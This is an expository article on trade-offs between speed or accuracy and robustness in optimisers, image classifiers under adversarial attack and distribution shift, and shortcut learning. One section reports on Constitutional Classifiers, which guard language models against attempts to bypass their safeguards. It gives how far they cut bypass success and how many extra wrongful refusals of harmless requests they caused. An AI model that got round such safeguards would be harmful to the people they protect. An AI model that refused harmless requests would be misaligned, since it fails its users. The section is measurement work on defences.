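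The trade-off arises partly because the step size is constant. If the step size is instead 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on, the first step removes the whole initial error, and the variance after *t* steps is 1/*t*. By step 19 it is as low as a constant step size of 0.1 can ever make it. Van Scoy and Lessard note that no method can make the average squared error shrink faster than 1/*t* in the long run, but they warn that shrinking steps can do poorly in practice, where training stops after a fixed number of steps. Shrinking steps do especially well in this example because its only curvature is known and equal to 1. They also fail if the minimum moves, because the thousandth step corrects only a thousandth of the error.

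The effect of noise also depends on where it enters. Rounding and communication errors disturb *x* itself instead of the slope. The variance then settles at 1/(*α*(2 − *α*)), which is 1.33 for a step size of 0.5 and 5.26 for 0.1. The smaller step size is both slower and noisier, because it corrects each disturbance too slowly. *Tradeoffs between convergence rate and noise amplification for momentum-based accelerated optimization algorithms* (Mohammadi, Razaviyayn and Jovanović, 2022) proves this for a broad family of algorithms. Slowing down can make the effect of slope noise as small as one likes, but below a certain speed it increases the effect of noise in *x*.

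### Optimisers as control systems

Lessard, Recht and Packard applied robust control to these algorithms in *Analysis and Design of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2014), the work Recht described in his 2015 interview. They treated the algorithm as a known linear system with a little memory, connected in a loop to an unknown component that takes in a position and returns a slope. They assumed only that the error function is bowl-shaped and that its curvature stays between a lowest value *m* and a highest value *L*. The condition ratio, *κ* = *L*/*m*, measures how hard the problem is. A high ratio means a long, narrow valley, where a step small enough to be safe across the valley makes little progress along it.

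The method then replaces the unknown component with inequalities that every slope function of this type satisfies. A computer searches for a quantity, similar to the energy of a mechanical system, that must shrink by a fixed factor at every step whenever the inequalities hold. If it finds one, the algorithm converges at that rate on every function in the class. A typical search takes less than 10 milliseconds on a laptop, regardless of how many variables the function has.

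One result resembles Doyle's optimal controller, which an actuator just over 1 percent too strong could make unstable. The step size that gives gradient descent its best guaranteed speed is 2/(*L* + *m*). Suppose that *κ* is 100 and that the measured slopes are 1 percent too steep. In the steepest direction, each step then multiplies the error by

1 − 1.01 × 200/101 = −1,

so the algorithm jumps from one side of the valley to the other forever. With the more common step size of 1/*L*, the factor is −0.01 and the slope error hardly matters. The price of this safety is about half the speed. Lessard and colleagues found the same limit numerically: with relative errors of 1 percent, the faster setting was no longer stable for ratios above 100.

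### The heavy-ball method

The heavy-ball method adds momentum to gradient descent, so that each step also repeats part of the previous one:

next *x* = *x* − *α* × slope + *β* × (*x* − previous *x*).

On quadratic functions, whose curvature is the same at every point, the heavy-ball method with its best settings is much faster than gradient descent. If the curvature ranges from 1 to 25 depending on direction (*κ* = 25), the best settings are a step size of *α* = 1/9 and a momentum of *β* = 4/9. In the long run, each step multiplies the error by about 0.67, compared with 0.92 for gradient descent with its best step size.

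The computer search could guarantee that these settings work on other bowl-shaped functions only for ratios up to about 18. That might have been a weakness of the analysis, so Lessard and colleagues looked for a real failure and found one at 25. Their function has one variable and its minimum at zero. Its slope is

- 25*x* when *x* is below 1;
- *x* + 24 when *x* is between 1 and 2;
- 25*x* − 24 when *x* is 2 or more.

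The method, when started at 3.3, settles into a repeating cycle of about 2.12, 0.65 and −1.80 and never approaches zero. The gentle stretch between 1 and 2 causes this, even though the cycle never lands on it. At 0.65 and −1.80, the slope is 25 times the distance from the minimum, but at 2.12 it is only about 14 times. The method would converge on a quadratic with either ratio, but here the ratio changes with position, and the timing of those changes sustains the cycle.

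The settings are therefore optimal for the class of functions they were tuned for but can fail outside it. Hernanz (2026) reports in *The Optimal Rate Constant of Heavy-Ball Momentum on Smooth Strongly Convex Functions* that another 2026 proof later established the exact threshold for these settings, 9 + 4√5 (about 17.9). Below this threshold they converge on every function in the class, and at or above it they fail on some.

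The 2014 paper had already suggested that settings that always converge lose nearly all the benefit. When the ratio is large, even the best momentum it could certify with a step size of 1/*L* was only comparable in speed to gradient descent. Fotopoulos, Helcig and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Acceleration of the Heavy-Ball Method in 1D*, proved that no constant settings keep the quadratic speed-up on the whole class, even for functions of one variable. Hernanz then showed that, for large ratios, the best constant settings are four times faster than gradient descent in the worst case.

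The table shows roughly how many steps each method needs to shrink the error a thousandfold when the ratio is 10,000, based on the rates Hernanz gives and leaving out constant factors.

| Method | Functions covered | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy-ball, tuned for quadratics | Quadratics only | 350 |
| Heavy-ball, any constant settings | Whole class | At least 8,600 |
| Gradient descent, best step size | Whole class | 34,500 |
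| Triple momentum | Whole class | 690 |

With the heavy-ball method, a guarantee for the whole class requires about 25 times as many steps. But the last row shows that this slowdown comes from the heavy-ball method, not from the problem itself. The triple momentum method also uses momentum, but measures the slope at a point other than the current one. This small change gives a guarantee for the whole class at half the speed of the fastest quadratic tuning. As with Boyd and Barratt's simple controllers, most of the trade-off came from considering only one type of design.

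These results also describe worst cases. The functions Hernanz uses to prove the lower limit aren't twice differentiable at the minimum. On smoother functions, a method that converges at all eventually converges as fast as it does on quadratic functions. Neural networks have error surfaces with many local minima instead of a single bowl, so none of these guarantees applies to training them.

### What momentum does to noise

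Even on quadratics, momentum increases the error caused by noisy gradients. Mohammadi and colleagues compare each method at its fastest settings. Heavy-ball settles faster than gradient descent but has a larger remaining variance, both by factors that grow with √*κ*. For *κ* = 10,000, it is roughly 100 times faster and 100 times noisier. They also prove that, for every constant setting in the family, the settling time multiplied by the noise amplification is at least of order *κ*². As with Bode's integral, the designer can exchange one for the other but cannot reduce both.

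Van Scoy and Lessard designed algorithms that come close to the best possible trade-off between speed and robustness to gradient errors. A single parameter adjusts the balance, and at its fastest setting the algorithms recover the fastest known methods. *Accelerated Gradient Methods with Biased Gradient Estimates* (2025) finds a similar trade-off when the errors may be biased, so the trade-off isn't limited to errors that average out. The paper also connects robustness to biased errors with the H-infinity measure from control theory.

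Momentum also makes an algorithm slow to change course. *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization* (2026) analyses a minimum that jumps between two positions. After a jump, the heavy-ball method needs time at least proportional to *κ*/(1 − *β*) to close a fixed share of the gap, so raising *β* from 0.9 to 0.99 makes this lower bound ten times larger.

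Some algorithms give up robustness without gaining speed. Muon is a recent optimiser for neural networks that reshapes each update so that it has the same strength in every direction. *Muon Under Gradient Noise and the Limits of Orthogonalization Near Optima* (2026) examines its behaviour close to a minimum, where the noise in the gradient is larger than the gradient itself. In a simplified model, ordinary momentum tuned to converge at the same rate always settles at a lower error than Muon. Near the end of training, then, Muon falls short of the best achievable trade-off between speed and robustness, though this doesn't tell us which method is better far from the minimum.

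### Accuracy and adversarial perturbations

For a trained model, the nearest equivalent of a control engineer's worst-case disturbance is an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input chosen to do the most harm to the output. In most experiments with images, the change may alter each colour value by at most a small amount *ε*. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under the worst permitted change to each image, so it is an average over images of worst-case results. It does not measure performance under disturbances that nobody designed, such as a new camera or a different hospital.

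*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a simple case in which the two accuracies must conflict. Each input belongs to one of two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. It has one strong feature, which equals the label with probability *p*, say 95 percent, and the opposite label otherwise. It also has *d* weak features, each equal to the label times a small number *η* plus random noise with variance 1.

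With 10,000 weak features and *η* = 0.03, a single weak feature points to the right class only 51 percent of the time. But the average of all the weak features has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so it is right 99.9 percent of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features. An adversary who may change every feature by 2*η*, or 0.06, can move the average from +0.03 to −0.03 and make it wrong 99.9 percent of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse it.

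The proof shows that no clever combination of features avoids the problem. Let *e*₁ be the classifier's error rate on unmodified inputs whose strong feature is right, and *e*₂ its error rate on those whose strong feature is wrong. Its overall error is then

*δ* = *p e*₁ + (1 − *p*) *e*₂.

Now the adversary reverses the weak features. An input whose strong feature is right becomes statistically identical to an unmodified input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier can't tell them apart, so it gets the attacked input right only as often as it gets the unmodified one wrong, which is *e*₂. By the same argument, it gets attacked inputs with a wrong strong feature right at the rate *e*₁. So

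robust accuracy = *p e*₂ + (1 − *p*) *e*₁ ≤ *δ* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

The inequality holds because *p* is at least one half. With *p* = 0.95 the multiplier is 19, so a classifier with 1 percent error has a robust accuracy of at most 19 percent. With 4 percent error the limit is 76 percent. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95 percent on both standard and robust accuracy, the best robust accuracy possible here. More training data wouldn't help, because the trade-off comes from the data distribution.

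### Training for robustness

The standard way to make a classifier robust is adversarial training, which Lee and colleagues borrowed for their controllers. For each batch of training images, the algorithm searches for the permitted changes that raise the model's error the most, then updates the model to reduce its error on the changed images. The search adds computation to every update.

Tsipras and colleagues measured how adversarial training affects accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Ordinary training gave 92.2 percent clean accuracy and less than 1 percent robust accuracy, even when each colour value could change by only 2 units out of 255. Adversarial training against changes of that size lowered clean accuracy to 89.6 percent and raised robust accuracy to 69.9 percent. Against changes of 8 units, clean accuracy fell to 79.6 percent and robust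 accuracy reached only 41.9 percent. The loss of clean accuracy grows quickly with the size of the allowed changes, much as the loss of performance does in control.

But adversarial training, which trains a network against small changes to its inputs, didn't always reduce clean accuracy. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it left clean accuracy at 99.4 percent, slightly above the ordinary network's 99.3, and raised robust accuracy from 29 to 95 percent. It also improved clean accuracy when training images were scarce, most clearly on the digits. Tsipras and colleagues explain that the altered images then act as useful extra data. As the training set grew, the benefit shrank and then became a loss.

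Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made the exchange explicit. They split robust error into natural error, where the model is wrong about the unmodified image, and boundary error, where it is right but a permitted change would alter its answer. Their method, TRADES, minimises

ordinary loss + *β* × (largest change in the model's predictions under a permitted perturbation).

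The number *β* sets how heavily training penalizes unstable predictions (it is unrelated to the momentum setting above). When *β* is zero, the model trains only for accuracy on clean images. As *β* rises, the model's predictions become steadier under small changes to each image, but they fit the labels less closely.

### Does the conflict apply to real images?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that the trade-off need not appear. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, an adversary can turn an input into something that might equally have come from the other class. Yang and colleagues checked whether this is possible in four image collections. They measured the distance between each image and the nearest image from a different class. Distance here is the largest change in any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

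| Images | Usual size of perturbation | Smallest distance between classes in training set |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (mostly animals) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The last two figures exclude a few duplicated or very noisy images. In every case, images from different classes differ by more than twice the largest permitted perturbation, so no permitted changes can make them identical.

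A perfect and robust classifier provably exists whenever classes are at least 2*r* apart. It assigns each image to the nearest class. An unmodified image is at distance zero from its own class and at least 2*r* from any other. After a change smaller than *r*, the image is less than *r* from its own class and more than *r* from the others, so the classifier's answer stays the same.

The proof is sound, but its classifier needs to know every image that could belong to each class, and the measurements cover only the images in the collections. If someone drew 50,000 examples from the model of Tsipras and colleagues, which has 10,000 weak features, any two would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, while the adversary can change each feature by only 0.06. The examples would easily pass the separation test, even though a trade-off provably exists for the distribution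 they come from. The measurements therefore show that a classifier can avoid the trade-off on the images in the collections, but they don't rule out a trade-off on new images.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) raises a different objection to the model, arguing that the altered inputs aren't proper adversarial examples. Once the adversary has reversed the weak features, most of the evidence favours the other class, so it is odd to count choosing that class as a mistake. The strength of this objection depends on what the weak features stand for. If they are patterns that people ignore, a picture of a dog still shows a dog after the change, and a classifier that calls it a cat is wrong. Tsipras and colleagues have such patterns in mind. They accept that a perfect and robust classifier may exist for a given set of images, but still expect a model to lose accuracy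 if it has to stop using these patterns.

### How much of the cost is waste?

Yang and colleagues also trained networks in several ways and tested them against changes of 0.031, or about 8 units out of 255. The table gives some of their results on CIFAR-10. Dropout, a standard technique, switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network relies less on details of the training set.

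| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5 | 43.5 |
| TRADES, *β* = 1 | 85.0 | 43.7 |
| TRADES, *β* = 3 | 85.6 | 46.6 |
| TRADES, *β* = 6 | 84.5 | 48.6 |
| TRADES, *β* = 3, with dropout | 86.4 | 49.0 |
| TRADES, *β* = 6, with dropout | 84.7 | 52.3 |

TRADES with *β* = 3 and dropout beats all four robust networks trained without dropout on both measures. So those four were inside the frontier, and a technique unrelated to adversaries improved them without lowering their accuracy. On the house numbers, dropout raised the clean accuracy of TRADES with *β* = 3 from 91.9 to 94.1 percent and its robust accuracy from 54.4 to 62.4 percent. But choosing between the two networks with dropout still means trading one measure for the other, and neither comes near the clean accuracy of ordinary training.

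The rest of the loss seems to arise because robustness on the training images doesn't carry over to new ones. The adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of about 93 percent on images it had trained on, but 43.5 percent on new ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that current training methods cause the trade-off. The gap between the two accuracies is at least good evidence that a shortage of data contributes to it.

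More data ought to help in that case. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) combines robust training with self-training, in which an ordinary classifier labels extra unlabelled images and the robust model learns from those as well. Later researchers generated the extra images instead. The top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, is a large network from 2024 that trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. It has 93.7 percent clean accuracy and 73.7 percent robust accuracy against changes of 8 units, compared with 79.6 and 41.9 percent for the network that Tsipras and colleagues trained against changes of the same size six years earlier.

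The clean accuracy of this network almost equals that of the ordinary network in the table above. This doesn't show that the trade-off has disappeared, because a fair comparison would need an ordinary network of the same size trained on the same 300 million images, which would probably score higher. The entry also doesn't separate the effect of the larger network from that of the data. A small change can still make the network misclassify about a quarter of the images. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories instead of ten, the top entry on RobustBench has 75.2 percent clean accuracy and only 42.7 percent robust accuracy.

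All robust accuracies are upper limits, because the testers may have missed some harmful changes. The second-ranked entry on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard scored 75.3 percent against the standard set of attacks, which would have put it first, but a stronger attack lowered its score to 73.1 percent.

### The cost of safeguards on language models

Developers of language models face a similar trade-off. They want a model to refuse dangerous requests however someone words them, which is a worst-case goal, but also to answer harmless requests promptly. Making the model more robust leads to wrongful refusals and extra computation, both of which are easy to measure.

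Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, measured robustness and performance for a safeguard built at Anthropic. Separate classifiers check what users write and what the model answers, and block anything that appears to give dangerous help. In automated tests, they cut the success rate of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also increased refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7 percent more computation. An earlier version had also resisted attack well but refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

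A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported a design that needs less computation in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A light check covers every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more computation. The system used a fortieth of the computation of a baseline classifier that judged whole conversations, and it refused 0.05 percent of real traffic. Here too, better engineering removed much of the performance loss that had seemed necessary for robustness. But while the designers can count wrongful refusals directly, they know how well the system resists attacks only from those that testers have tried.

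## Do more accurate models also hold up better when conditions change?

Most changes that affect a deployed model are ordinary events rather than attacks. A hospital buys a new scanner, or a wildlife camera moves to another forest, and the pictures stop resembling the ones the model learned from. Researchers call this distribution shift. The most accurate models usually aren't the ones it harms most, which suggests that accuracy and robustness don't always compete. Some of the best evidence comes from Recht's own research group.

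### Rebuilding two famous tests

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in a thousand categories. They repeated the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew new pictures from the same source, and two graduate students labelled them, as students had done for the original. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as the originals and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to pick out those that showed the right object. They then tested models from about ten years of research on 2,000 new CIFAR-10 pictures and 10,000 new ImageNet pictures.

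| Test | Model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best network | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (an older method) | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best network | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet (an early deep network) | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |

Every model was less accurate on the new pictures than on the original test, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and roughly 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the drop was equal to about five years of progress. But the ranking of the models hardly changed. Each extra point of accuracy on the original test was associated with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 pictures and 1.1 on the new ImageNet pictures.

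The newest models' lead over older ones grew on the new test pictures. It should have shrunk if they had merely adapted to the original pictures, on which researchers had tuned their models for years. Recht and colleagues think the new pictures were slightly harder. They made three versions of the new ImageNet test, all with correct labels, which differed in how many workers had picked each picture. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version with the least agreement among workers and 2.1 points higher on the version with the most. A seemingly minor choice in preparing the data therefore changed average accuracy by about 14 points.

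Whether the more accurate models lost less depends on how the loss is measured. They lost fewer percentage points of accuracy, at least on CIFAR-10. But the best network's error rate there almost tripled, from 1.6 to 4.5 percent, while that of random features slightly less than doubled, from 14.4 to 26.9 percent.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of the pattern that suggests a fairer unit. Suppose that each classifier has a skill *s*, that each picture has a difficulty, and that the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², then

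accuracy = Φ((*s* − *μ*)/√(*σ*² + 1)),

where Φ turns a position on the standard bell curve into the share of the curve below it. If the new pictures are harder on average but equally varied, the number inside Φ falls by the same amount for every classifier. This is almost exactly what happened on CIFAR-10, where it fell from 2.14 to 1.70 for the best network and from 1.06 to 0.62 for random features. On ImageNet it fell slightly more for the best network (0.36) than for AlexNet (0.31).

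Measured this way, the more accurate classifiers were about as sensitive to the change as the less accurate ones, and did better on the new pictures because they were already more accurate on the old ones. This result is weaker than the claim that accuracy brings robustness, but it still contradicts a simple trade-off between the two, because designers who improved accuracy on the old pictures also improved it on the new ones.

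### Effective robustness

Robustness under distribution shift can mean a small drop in accuracy or high accuracy on the shifted data. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the more robust model depends on the definition. One model's accuracy falls from 80 percent on the original test to 75 percent on the shifted test, and another's falls from 90 to 76. The first loses 5 points and the second loses 14, but the second is more accurate on both tests.

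Taori and colleagues call the 80 percent model more robust. To separate robustness from ordinary accuracy, they define

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − the accuracy that ordinary models with the same standard accuracy reach there.

If ordinary models follow the line that Recht and colleagues fitted to ImageNet, where new accuracy is about 1.11 times the original minus 20.2 points, an ordinary 80 percent model would score 68.6 percent on the shifted test. The 80 percent model in the example is therefore 6.4 points better than expected. An ordinary 90 percent model would score 79.7 percent, so the 90 percent model in the example is 3.7 points worse than expected. (This second estimate extends the line a little beyond the data, since no model they tested exceeded 83 percent.) A buyer who cared only about these two tests should still choose the 90 percent model. Effective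 robustness is more useful for judging training methods, because it subtracts the gain on shifted data that would be expected from higher accuracy alone.

A method can score well on effective robustness and still be useless. Taori and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks on short video clips, scoring each network on the frame it handled worst. On one set of clips, the networks' effective robustness averaged 6.7 points. But for ResNet-50, a common type of network, adversarial training lowered accuracy on those worst frames by an average of 8.5 points. Like the slow delivery robot at the start, these networks' performance varied little, but their worst case was poor.

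Across 204 ImageNet models, most methods meant to improve robustness did not improve it under natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but the gains were small. Three networks trained this way had effective robustness of 2.1, 1.5 and 1.1 points. A fourth had none, although it was trained on the same 300 million images as one of the three.

### Accuracy on the line

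In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested more than 3,000 models to find out how general the pattern was. They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data, using the bell-curve scale described above, and measured how closely the points followed a straight line, with 1 being a perfect fit. The fit was 0.996 for the rebuilt ImageNet test and 0.984 for satellite images, where models trained on pictures from 2002 to 2013 had to classify pictures from 2016 to 2018. The satellite result used each model's accuracy in the region of the world where it did worst, so the pattern isn't limited to average accuracy.

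Training longer, using more data of the same kind, or changing the network size moved a model along the line but not off it. Old methods such as nearest neighbours followed the same line as deep networks.

Tissue slides from breast cancer patients were an exception. Models that were 95 percent accurate on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 percent, no better than chance, to 95 percent on slides from a new one. The hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. The variation remained even after averaging ten training runs of each model, so a developer who knew only a model's accuracy at the familiar hospitals could have predicted very little about its accuracy at the new one.

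In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) observe that more accurate ImageNet models correctly classify almost every image that weaker ones do. For any two of the 66 models they examined, the weaker model alone was right on fewer than 9 percent of images, and for most pairs on fewer than 5 percent. They prove that when models are nested in this way, their accuracies before and after a shift must lie close to a line unless the shift is large.

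Their proof also shows how the pattern can break. Suppose three perfectly nested models score 60, 70 and 80 percent. If the pictures that only the better two get right grow from 10 to 40 percent of the data, the scores could become 50, 90 and 90. The old and new scores would then no longer follow a line, although no model would have overtaken a better one. For the order to reverse, the new data must contain many more of the pictures that only the weaker model gets right.

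### What broader training data changed

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million images from the web with their captions. Without training on ImageNet, it classified ImageNet photographs about as accurately as a good ordinary network, and it lost far less accuracy on several shifted versions of the test. This gain in effective robustness was much larger than Taori and colleagues had found a year earlier.

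Designers can lose part of this gain when they fine-tune such a model, which means training it further on data for one task. Fine-tuning raises accuracy on that task, but accuracy on shifted data may rise less, or fall. Ananya Kumar and colleagues argued in 2022 that the cause is often a new, untrained output layer, whose early errors distort what the rest of the network has already learned. Training the output layer first reduces the damage. In 2021, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned networks recovered much of the lost robustness and often improved accuracy on the task as well. Much of the apparent trade-off therefore came from the way people fine-tuned the models.

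Variety in the training data seems to matter more for robustness than quantity. In *Control+Shift*, Friedman and Chowers (2024) used an image generator to make training pictures and shifted test pictures, so they could set the strength of the shift. Doubling the number of training pictures from the same source barely changed robustness. Randomly altering the pictures during training improved both ordinary accuracy and robustness in every model they tried, though accuracy still fell by about 10 points under the shift.

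It is harder to tell how much designers have learned about robustness beyond the benefit of using broader data. According to *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, scores on tests of unfamiliar data have risen sharply, but it remains unclear whether the gains come from better fine-tuning methods or better pretrained models.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* describes a model trained on images in which cows are mostly on grass and camels are mostly on sand. The model might then label any animal on grass as a cow.

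Suppose a shortcut is right 95 percent of the time in training but only 50 percent in use, while a stable cue is right 85 percent of the time in both. A model trained for accuracy follows the shortcut whenever the two disagree, because the shortcut is more reliable in training. Its accuracy then falls from 95 percent in training to 50 percent in use. A model that uses only the stable cue is 10 points less accurate in training but 35 points more accurate in use.

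The shortcut can still be the better choice if most cases in use resemble the training data. If a share *p* of them do, its average accuracy is 50 + 45*p* percent, which exceeds the stable cue's 85 percent when *p* is more than about 78 percent. A designer who cares about average accuracy might then reasonably keep the shortcut, though the stable cue remains the better choice for anyone concerned with the worst case.

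If there are two more stable cues, each also right 85 percent of the time, and all the cues err independently, a majority vote of the three stable cues is right 93.9 percent of the time. If the shortcut is also available, the most accurate rule in training is to follow the stable cues when all three agree and the shortcut when they don't.

| Cues the model has | Accuracy in training (%) | Accuracy in use (%) |
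|---|---|---|
| Shortcut and one stable cue | 95.0 | 50.0 |
| Shortcut and three stable cues | 97.8 | 80.5 |
| One stable cue | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Three stable cues | 93.9 | 93.9 |

Of the two models with the shortcut, the one more accurate in training is also much more accurate in use. A researcher who compared only these two would find no conflict between accuracy and robustness. But removing the shortcut from the more accurate model would lower its accuracy by about 4 points in training and raise it by about 13 in use. Accuracy on the line can therefore coexist with a real trade-off that comparing the tested models would not show.

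Shortcuts can do more harm if their link to the right answer reverses. In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), colour matched the right answer up to 98 percent of the time in training and was wrong just as often in the test. A model trained in the ordinary way reached nearly 99 percent accuracy on the training data but 14 percent in the test, while a model that used only shape stayed near 85 percent in both. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) describes a similar effect in a system that finds vehicles in photographs. Strengthening the link between colour and vehicle type from 0.75 to 0.9 raised accuracy for trucks by 4.2 percent but lowered the score for trucks on an unbiased test by 21 percent.

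Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show that models pick up shortcuts even in easy tasks, where one would expect them to succeed without any. Broad training data hasn't removed the problem. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested large models that handle both images and text on questions where shortcuts mislead, and the best scored 37.9 percent. That score is from mid-2025, so it doesn't show what the latest models can do.

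### Do special training methods help?

Researchers have proposed many ways to train models that ignore shortcuts, but the results depend heavily on the test. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared methods designed for unfamiliar data on seven sets of images under equal conditions, and found that ordinary training, done carefully, did as well as any of them. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) presents a method that prepares for a range of plausible shifts. On tests built around a known shortcut, it reports accuracy 38.9 percent higher than ordinary training where the background is misleading, and 49.5 percent higher where a person's gender is. The method also uses a few unlabelled examples from the new conditions, which designers don't always have.

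These results are compatible if the seven image sets contain few shortcuts that fail in the test. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that simple, strong shortcuts such as colour are much easier to remove than subtle ones spread over many features. The amount of training data matters too. With 500 coloured digits, ordinary training reached 69 percent accuracy under the shift, while a model that saw the digits in grey, and so couldn't use colour, reached 82 percent. With 2,000 digits, the accuracies were 90 and 93 percent, so a shortage of data had caused most of the gap.

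### What an average can hide

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues found real data on which higher accuracy under familiar conditions went with lower accuracy under new ones. They also point out that researchers often keep only the models that do best on familiar data. Where the relationship is inverse, this discards the most robust models before anyone tests them on new data.

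In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem inside test sets that show accuracy on the line. They trained hundreds or thousands of models for each task and recorded which test examples each model got right. They then used a search algorithm to look for a large group of examples on which the models that were better on familiar data did worse.

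When models were tested on chest X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital system, the overall correlation between their accuracy on familiar data and on the new X-rays was 0.86. But in a group of 55,000 images, 77 percent of the total, it was −0.60. Models with better overall performance did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest or certain conditions of the lining around the lungs. In other tests, the groups with a negative correlation were smaller, making up half of a set of online comments, for example, and 6 percent of a set of sketches.

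Such a result is possible because a large gain on a few patients can outweigh a small loss on many. A model that is 2 points worse on 77 percent of patients and 10 points better on the rest is about 0.8 points better overall.

The algorithm searched for negative correlations, so it was likely to find some. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by checking the groups on models not used in the search. Random groups of the same size kept the positive correlation, and groups of the hardest examples showed almost no correlation, so the result isn't just due to difficult or mislabelled pictures. But a correlation of −0.60 doesn't measure how many points of accuracy the better models lost. It is also unclear how well a hospital could identify in advance the patients for whom a model that is more accurate overall does worse.

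Salaudeen also worked with Sanmi Koyejo on *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, which derives the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on shortcuts and shows that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. Most leading test sets still show accuracy on the line, so the paper concludes that they are unsuitable for testing robustness to shortcuts. It recommends data from naturally occurring disruptions such as a pandemic.

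This weakens the case that accuracy brings robustness, because many of the tests used to support it couldn't have revealed the conflict. But it doesn't show that the conflict is common. A test set chosen because shortcuts fail on it can show how badly a model might do, but not how often shortcuts fail in real use. Researchers now disagree mostly about how often that happens, and the answer probably differs a lot between fields such as satellite imaging and hospital records.

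### Would causal features avoid the trade-off?

If shortcuts are the problem, designers might restrict a model to features that cause the outcome. Smoking raises the risk of diabetes everywhere, the argument goes, whereas the link between diabetes and having health insurance depends on the country. A theorem supports this idea when the causal mechanism stays fixed and the model has all the causes. A predictor based on those causes then has the lowest possible worst-case error when the other features may change by any amount.

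In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt tested whether models restricted to causal features hold up better when conditions change. They used 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. In every task, models that used all the available features were more accurate than the causal models, under both familiar and new conditions. Their accuracy also dropped no more than that of the causal models when conditions changed. Nastl and Hardt don't dispute the theorem behind the idea, but they doubt that real data of this kind meet its assumptions.

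In some tasks, the causal models were restricted to very few features. Those predicting deaths in hospital used only 5 of 7,491, which excluded much useful information along with any shortcuts. But models using a broader selection of 1,445 possibly causal features didn't beat those using the full set either.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that some supposedly causal features were among the least stable. In three of the tasks, several of them changed the most in their relationship to the outcome, while many non-causal features hardly changed. Using all the features is then the sensible choice, just as three stable cues beat one in the example above.

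They also built a simple case in which causal features win. The outcome is

*y* = *ax* + *s* × (a weighted sum of other features) + noise,

where *x* is the causal feature and *s* is 1 in training. Suppose that *x* is independent of the other features, and that both the weighted sum and the noise have variance 1. The average squared error in use is then 1 + (*s* − 1)² for a model that uses everything and 1 + *s*² for one that uses only *x*. If nothing changes, the errors are 1 and 2, and the full model is better. If *s* becomes −1, they are 5 and 2, and the causal model is better. They are equal at *s* = ½, so the other features must lose more than half of their influence before it pays to ignore them.

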